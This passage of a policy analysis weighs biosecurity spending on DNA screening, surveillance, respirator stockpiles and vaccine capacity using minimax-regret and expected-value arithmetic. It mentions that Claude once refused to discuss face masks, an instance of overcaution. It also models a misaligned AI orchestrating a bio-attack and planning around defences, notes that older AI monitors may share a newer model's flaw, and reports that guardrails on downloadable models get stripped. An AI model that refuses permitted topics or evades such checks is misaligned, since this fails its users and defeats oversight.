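The cancelled projects needed only a small chance of success to justify their $500 million cost. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity for 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year in place three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion during COVID-19. A 1 in 2,600 chance of producing one such gain would have covered the cost. It is fairer to compare the projects with whatever the department buys instead, and whole-virus vaccines may be the better choice against some diseases. But in the Glennerster model, there is a 15 per cent chance that only mRNA vaccines work against the next pandemic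 virus, so giving them up entirely worldwide would cut the chance of having any working vaccine from 80 to 65 per cent.

Slower progress on mRNA could also mean that governments have to pay to replace expiring vaccines for longer, because they have to store more doses in advance if they can't make a vaccine quickly.

### Results in each scenario

The table shows where each kind of stockpile is likely to help.

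| | No attack | Individual or small group | State programme | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products for one agent | Only against that disease or a close relative | Good if the attacker uses that agent | Poor if the state chooses another | Poor if the system chooses another |
| Respirators and similar equipment | Good against airborne disease | Good against airborne disease | Good, but demand could be larger | Some help, perhaps not enough |
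| Vaccine capacity | Good after several months | Good after several months | Good if the outbreak is slow enough | Doubtful if the system can plan around it |

Products for one agent depend on a guess about what the attacker will use. Let m be the chance that the stockpile contains the right product, and r the share of the loss that it then prevents. The break-even probability from the earlier formula becomes

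C / (m × r × L)

where C is again the annual cost and L the loss from an attack. Take the $396 million a year for smallpox and anthrax products, and suppose that an attack would cost $1 trillion and the right product would prevent half of that. If m is one half, the products are worth buying when the annual chance of an attack is above 0.16 per cent. If m is one twentieth, the threshold is 1.6 per cent. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 0.2 per cent after the laboratory trial, so the purchase passes on the first value of m and fails badly on the second. A loss of $1 trillion is also generous for anthrax, which does not normally spread from one person to another.

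The value of m is probably highest for an attacker with few skills, who may be able to use only a familiar agent. A state can find out roughly what its rival has stockpiled and choose an agent that the stockpile doesn't cover. If AI tools widen the choice of agents, m will fall for all attackers, even if the chance of an attack rises.

Natural outbreaks already show how narrow these products can be. According to ASPR, American regilators have licensed vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species of Ebola virus. In July 2026, during an outbreak of the related Bundibugyo virus, ASPR was still planning to begin developing products against it. BARDA is trying to make drugs less specific. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a $150 million competition for drugs that each treat several viruses from one family, including the family that contains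 dengue and Zika. The nine winners so far each have $2.5 million for early research, so any product for the stockpile is years away.

There is still a case for keeping some smallpox and anthrax products. They may push an attacker towards a less familiar agent. They also have few other buyers, and ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if the government stops buying them. Restarting production could take years, so cancelling an order is hard to reverse. These are good reasons to keep a modest stock and the ability to make more, but not to spend most of the budget on the stock.

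Respirators depend much less on such guesses. They filter particles regardless of which microbe the particles carry, and workers can put them on during the first days of an outbreak, before anyone knows what it is or who caused it. They do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Their effect in practice is also uncertain, because people wear them badly or take them off, and trials comparing N95s with surgical masks in hospitals have given mixed results. Reusable respirators filter well, but some workers find them uncomfortable and hard to talk through.

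Even so, the respirators would need to prevent only a small share of a pandemic's damage to break even. If a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1 per cent annual chance of occurring, reusable respirators costing $220 million a year would break even by saving the United States $22 billion per pandemic. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the country about $16 trillion. The reusable respirators would have to prevent about 0.14 per cent of that loss, and the disposable ones about 0.9 per cent. Respirators for essential workers are therefore probably no-regret in the loose sense, and the case is stronger for the reusable ones.

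Vaccine capacity passes the same test on Glennerster and colleagues' estimate, but more has to go right for it to work. Scientists have to find an effective vaccine, governments have to maintain the factories for decades, and there has to be enough time to make and distribute the vaccine during the outbreak. Against a misaligned AI, people would also need factories and software that the system did not control. Neither respirators nor vaccine capacity is strictly no-regret, because antibiotics would save more lives than either in an anthrax attack.

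A promise to double the stockpile could therefore mean buying supplies that are worth having even if no attack occurs, or supplies that are useful only if an attacker chooses a particular microbe. Official budgets make the two hard to tell apart. The American stockpile appears as a single line of about $1 billion, while most of the money for vaccine capacity is in BARDA's budget. The president's request for 2027 would cut BARDA's main budget line from $1.05 billion to $654 million and add $317 million to a separate line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. Those totals don't show whether the country would be better protected, because that depends on how much of the money goes to respirators and factories and how much to replacing expired anthrax drugs.

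## Combining the measures in a portfolio

A government can pay for screening, surveillance and stockpiles in the same year. Because the three do badly in different scenarios, a mix can have a smaller maximum regret than any one alone. The best proportions depend on how much good each measure would do in each scenario, and people dispute some of those figures.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has $1 billion to divide between screening, surveillance and a general stockpile of respirators and similar equipment. The figures below are invented and give the net benefit, in billions of dollars, of spending the whole budget on one measure.

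| | Natural outbreak | Lone attacker | State programme | Misaligned AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | −1 | 30 | −1 | 5 | 16 |
| Surveillance | 15 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| General stockpile | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

Screening's largest regret is $16 billion, in a natural outbreak, where it loses $1 billion and surveillance would have gained $15 billion. The largest regret for both surveillance and the stockpile is $18 billion, against a lone attacker, where each gains $12 billion and screening would have gained $30 billion. If the government had to choose one measure, screening would be the minimax-regret choice, even though it wastes the whole budget in two of the four scenarios.

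Now suppose the government can split the money, and that half the money buys half the benefit. If a share s goes to screening and the rest to surveillance, the regret is 16s in a natural outbreak and 18(1 − s) against a lone attacker. Spending more on screening raises one and lowers the other, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal:

16s = 18(1 − s), so s = 18/34

The minimax-regret portfolio puts about 53 per cent of the money into screening and 47 per cent into surveillance, with a maximum regret of about $8.5 billion. The regrets in the state and AI scenarios are smaller, at $7.8 billion and $6.5 billion. The stockpile gets nothing, because moving money to it from surveillance would increase the regret in a natural outbreak without reducing the regret against a lone attacker.

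Mixing screening and surveillance helps because the two have their largest regrets in different scenarios. Surveillance and the stockpile both have a regret of $18 billion against a lone attacker, so every mix of those two has a maximum regret of $18 billion. Spreading money over several measures therefore does not protect against a large regret if they all do badly in the same scenario.

### The difference from a financial portfolio

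Investors also spread their money, but they usually do it with estimates of how much each asset's return varies and how closely the returns move together. If two shares have the same standard deviation σ (a measure of how much returns vary) and a correlation of ρ, a portfolio with half its money in each has a standard deviation of

σ√((1 + ρ) / 2)

With σ at 20 per cent, the result is about 14 per cent if the returns are uncorrelated and still 20 per cent if they always move together. Investors can estimate σ and the correlation from years of daily prices, though the estimates may be wrong in a crash.

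A biosecurity planner can't do the same calculation without probabilities for the scenarios. The planner can find the minimax-regret mix from the payoffs alone, but that mix limits regret, not variation in benefits. An investor wants steadier returns, and in the example the stockpile has the steadiest benefits, between $10 billion and $12 billion in every scenario. The minimax-regret mix leaves out the stockpile, and its benefit ranges from about $4 billion to $22 billion.

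Some researchers have also tried to choose financial portfolios without probabilities. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023), in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, warn that using the wrong probability distributions leads to failure. In their method, the investor makes one initial allocation before knowing which scenario will occur, and plans a later adjustment for each. A biosecurity funder could likewise start building factories now, because they take years, and keep some money back for things it can buy quickly. But the method still relies on judgement, because the investor must set a goal for each objective in each scenario and decide how much missing it would matter.

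### Manski's case for diversifying

Manski has a general formula for splitting a budget between two options when the odds are unknown. Let M₁ be the largest amount by which option 1 beats option 2 in any scenario, and M₂ the largest amount by which option 2 beats option 1. The minimax-regret share for option 1 is

M₁ / (M₁ + M₂)

and the maximum regret is

M₁M₂ / (M₁ + M₂)

Screening beats surveillance by at most 18, and surveillance beats screening by at most 16, so the minimax-regret split again puts 53 per cent into screening, with a maximum regret of 8.5. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) compares such a split with the choice of a planner who must put everything into one option. That planner's maximum regret is the smaller of the two margins, M₁ and M₂, which here is 16. Splitting between two options can at best halve this figure, and does so only when M₁ and M₂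 are equal.

Minimax regret normally leads to diversifying. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a choice between two medical treatments when some patients' outcomes are missing. Under minimax regret, everyone gets the same treatment only if that treatment is better whatever the missing outcomes were, and otherwise patients are split between the two.

In all four scenarios, some single measure would have done better than the mix, so a critic could object that the mix is sure to be wrong. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, accepts that a split makes both kinds of error, but each is smaller than the error from putting everything into the wrong option. This is a good reply for a government that a large mistake would ruin, but it is less convincing for one that could absorb the loss and has some idea of the odds.

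Manski's adaptive diversification is also meant to produce evidence about which policies work. The American government did something like this in the late 1980s, when it encouraged states to try variations on a welfare programme and evaluate them. It could now pay some states to test sewage and others to swab travellers, and see which method finds outbreaks sooner.

Across a whole biosecurity budget, there would be more evidence about some measures than others. Natural outbreaks test surveillance every year, but nobody sees how well a stockpile works against an engineered pandemic. A government that followed the evidence would tend to move money towards measures that do well in ordinary years, whether or not they protect best against an attack.

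### Changing one disputed number

The most disputable figure in the example is the stockpile's $12 billion benefit against a misaligned AI. People who expect such a system to overwhelm any defence would put the benefit near zero. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more hopeful. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that even a superintelligent system would need a laboratory, equipment and people able to use it, so defenders would have several chances to obstruct the system.

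Moulange did not put a value on a stockpile, but someone who thought respirators would keep power stations and hospitals running through such an attack might raise the figure from 12 to 40.

| Stockpile's benefit in the AI scenario | Screening | Surveillance | Stockpile | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 9.4 |
| 40 | 34% | 0% | 66% | 11.9 |

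Changing one number has raised the stockpile's share from nothing to two thirds and left surveillance with no money, even though surveillance would do exactly as much good as before. The mix stays the same for any value of that number from zero to about 14, so a pessimist and a moderate could agree on the budget. Above 14 the stockpile's share grows quickly, and at about 27 surveillance stops receiving money.

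Minimax regret therefore doesn't require the planner to estimate probabilities, but it does require judging the stakes, and the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate. With the original figures, screening and surveillance would have equal expected benefits for a planner who thought a natural outbreak 53 per cent likely and a lone attacker 47 per cent likely. With the stockpile's benefit at 40, screening and the stockpile would have equal expected benefits for a planner who thought a lone attacker 66 per cent likely and a misaligned AI 34 per cent likely. Revising the estimate of what respirators could save has thus had the same effect on the budget as raising the probability of the AI scenario from zero to 34 per cent.

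A funder who uses the rule should therefore publish the payoffs with the recommended shares, and say how far each payoff could move before the shares change. The funder should also publish the list of options and check how changes to it affect the shares, since adding an option nobody would choose can change them too.

### When benefits do not scale with spending

So far, half the money has bought half the benefit. Real programmes often don't work that way.

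Some measures need a minimum amount of money or participation before they have much effect. In the Institute for Progress model, DNA screening achieves little until more than half of companies take part. Suppose screening in the example protects nobody until it has 60 per cent of the budget. The 53–47 split would then waste the screening money and leave a regret of about $25 billion against a lone attacker, which is worse than the maximum regret for any single measure. Raising screening's share to 60 per cent would reduce the maximum regret to $9.6 billion. The government should either fund enough screening to pass the threshold or fund none.

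Laws can be all-or-nothing too. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent a planner from treating similar people differently. A government bound by such a rule couldn't require only 53 per cent of DNA companies to screen. In the formal theory, it could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to pass the law, with the same expected regret as a split, but a minister would probably find that hard to defend in public.

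Diminishing returns strengthen the case for a mix. If spending half the budget on a measure buys three quarters of its benefit, dividing the money equally between surveillance and the stockpile gives these results.

| | Natural outbreak | Lone attacker | State programme | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance alone | 15 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Stockpile alone | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half on each | 18.75 | 18 | 16.5 | 13.5 |

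The mix beats both single measures in every scenario, so a planner should prefer it whether or not they know the odds. Where this holds, it is a better argument for diversifying than minimax regret. It probably holds for surveillance, because each doubling of sequencing brings the alarm forward by only one doubling time of the outbreak.

Some measures also work much better together. Early warning and a respirator stockpile each do little good alone, because people have to know there is an outbreak and have respirators to wear. Suppose a warning alone would prevent 10 per cent of the loss and a stockpile alone 15 per cent, but the two together would prevent 45 per cent. A planner who assessed them separately would expect a total of 25 per cent and might reject both. The payoff table therefore needs a row for the combination.

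The parts of a single measure can also depend on each other. IFP argues that screening needs wide coverage, effective checks and uncertainty about which companies screen, and that failing on any one of these defeats the system. Suppose coverage doubles from 40 to 80 per cent of orders. The share of all dangerous orders stopped rises by 20 percentage points if the checks catch half of the dangerous orders they screen, and by 36 if they catch nine in ten. Spending on either coverage or checks therefore achieves more when the other is already strong.

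Moulange gives a real example of two capabilities working together to identify an attacker. After Russian military intelligence used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, British government scientists identified the chemical, and the prime minister was able to tell Parliament that Russia was responsible. He thinks the scientists' work alone would not have been enough and that other intelligence helped identify the source. Similarly, laboratories might show that a virus was engineered, but intelligence agencies would probably have to find out who made it.

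### Layers that fail together

Specialists often recommend layered defence, in which an attack has to get past several measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that the experts it consulted disagreed or were unsure about timelines but converged on layers covering both AI and biology, including synthesis screening and safeguards on AI models.

If three layers each miss half of all threats and their failures are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, of threats get through. If all three miss the same threats, 50 per cent get through, and two of the layers add nothing. The table shows these extremes and two invented cases in between. In every case, each of the first three layers misses half of all threats on its own.

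| How the failures are related | Get through three layers | Get through four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| One shared cause defeats every layer a fifth of the time | 24% | 22% |
| Half the attackers are skilled (each layer misses 90%) and half are not (each misses 10%) | 37% | 33% |
| All layers miss the same threats | 50% | 50% |

When layers fail from a shared cause, the result is a common-mode failure. In the second row, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps. Halving the chance of the shared failure, without otherwise improving the layers, would reduce the share that gets through three layers from 24 to about 15 per cent. Fixing the weakness would be better value than adding a layer unless the fix cost much more.

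The CDC's sewage testing, the American stockpile and BARDA's vaccine contracts all belong to one department, so a single budget cut or hostile secretary could weaken all three. Putting the programmes in separate departments would reduce that risk but make it harder for them to work together during an outbreak.

Shared data systems can also cause safeguards to fail together. The shared credential that IFP proposes for researchers would work with both AI platforms and DNA companies, and could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company would notice. But if someone compromised the credential system, controls on AI tools and on DNA orders could both fail at once. The centralised, AI-enabled screening system proposed in a Belfer Center publication would raise a similar problem. Separate audits and a fallback that does not depend on the shared database would preserve some of the independence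 assumed in the arithmetic.

AI could become a shared cause of failure if the same model checks customers for DNA companies and reviews suspicious sequences for health agencies. Moulange suggests that slightly older AI models could help spot dangerous orders placed by a superintelligent system. That might work, but an older model trained by the same developer in much the same way could share the flaw that made the newer one dangerous.

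In the third row of the table, layers fail together even without a shared component, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one can probably defeat the others. Moulange thinks AI gives the most help to people with intermediate skills, such as capable doctoral students, and he has seen little evidence that it helps novices. If he is right, AI will increase the number of attackers who get past several layers, and tests on amateurs will overstate how well layered defence works.

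### The forecast that combines two measures

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the experts' estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent when they assumed mandatory screening, safeguards against misuse of AI models, and a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary instead of open for anyone to download. The fall therefore cannot be credited to screening alone. Screening might account for most of it or very little, or the measures might work only in combination.

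The reduction in risk credited to each measure depends on the order of adoption, even if the measures are equally effective. Suppose screening and the AI precautions each cut whatever risk remains by about 43 per cent. The first one adopted would reduce the risk from 1.25 to about 0.7 per cent, a fall of 0.54 percentage points, and the second would remove another 0.31. Screening would therefore appear nearly twice as useful if it were adopted first. A funder deciding whether to add screening needs forecasts of its effect both with and without the AI precautions in place.

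### Moulange's ranking

Moulange groups the possible responses into three kinds and ranks them by how robust he expects them to be. He puts most hope in faster development of defensive technology. Guardrails, which make AI systems refuse dangerous requests, rank second. Access controls, which limit who can use the most capable tools, rank last. He thinks they are useful and buy time, but are not enough alone.

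His doubts about guardrails are mainly about models that anyone can download and alter. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that new guardrails for these models have repeatedly failed within months, and that he expects even the most promising kind to become cheaper to remove. He would give a taskforce about 12 months to find something better, and stop relying on the idea if it failed. He is more optimistic about guardrails on models that companies keep on their own computers, although a single capable model without them would undo much of the benefit. Guardrails can also interfere with other defences. He and Wiblin recall that Anthropic's Claude once refused to discuss face masks, a problem they say the company has since reduced.

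Among defensive technologies, he slightly prefers metagenomic surveillance and attribution, both of which AI helps. He adds that the world will need "approximately all of them".

The ranking is one specialist's opinion about how long each kind of defence will last, and it barely covers cost or how much harm each would prevent this year. A guardrail that works for three years could be well worth funding if the alternative takes five years to build, so a funder could accept the ranking and still spend heavily on guardrails now. Moulange's view that almost everything is needed is also harder to act on with a small budget, because splitting it among a dozen projects might leave them all too small to work.

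### When to concentrate the budget

A funder that manages to find a strictly no-regret measure should spend its whole budget on it. Concentrating the budget also makes sense when a programme needs a lot of funding to work and the funder can fully fund only one.

The expected-value case for concentrating spending on one measure is broader. Suppose the funder trusts these odds: 90 per cent for a natural outbreak, 6 per cent for a lone attacker, 3 per cent for a state and 1 per cent for a misaligned AI. With the original payoffs, and benefits that scale with spending, screening has an expected net benefit of $0.9 billion, the stockpile $10.2 billion and surveillance $14.6 billion. The 53–47 mix of screening and surveillance has an expected net benefit of $7.3 billion, half that of surveillance alone. No mix would do better than surveillance alone, because the expected benefit of a mix is a weighted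 average of the expected benefits of its parts.

This argument is strong for a funder that wants to save as many lives as possible and values each life equally, because it has no reason to give up expected lives saved to reduce later regret. The expected-value allocation also holds over a wider range of the disputed number in this example. At a 1 per cent chance of the AI scenario, the stockpile's benefit there would have to exceed $450 billion before it overtook surveillance, whereas minimax regret starts to shift money at $14 billion. But past $450 billion, the entire budget would move to the stockpile at once. That threshold also depends on the 1 per cent figure, and nobody can estimate the odds of the AI scenario. At 12 per cent, with the other odds reduced in proportion, the threshold would fall to about $40 billion.

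Small funders have another reason to concentrate their spending, which doesn't depend on trusting the odds. The public's protection depends on everyone's combined spending, so a foundation does not need a balanced portfolio of its own. If a government already spends $1 billion on surveillance and nothing on screening, a foundation that wants the 53–47 mix should put its whole $50 million into screening, provided that is enough to achieve something. It should also find out what other foundations are planning, because several could all decide to fill the same gap.
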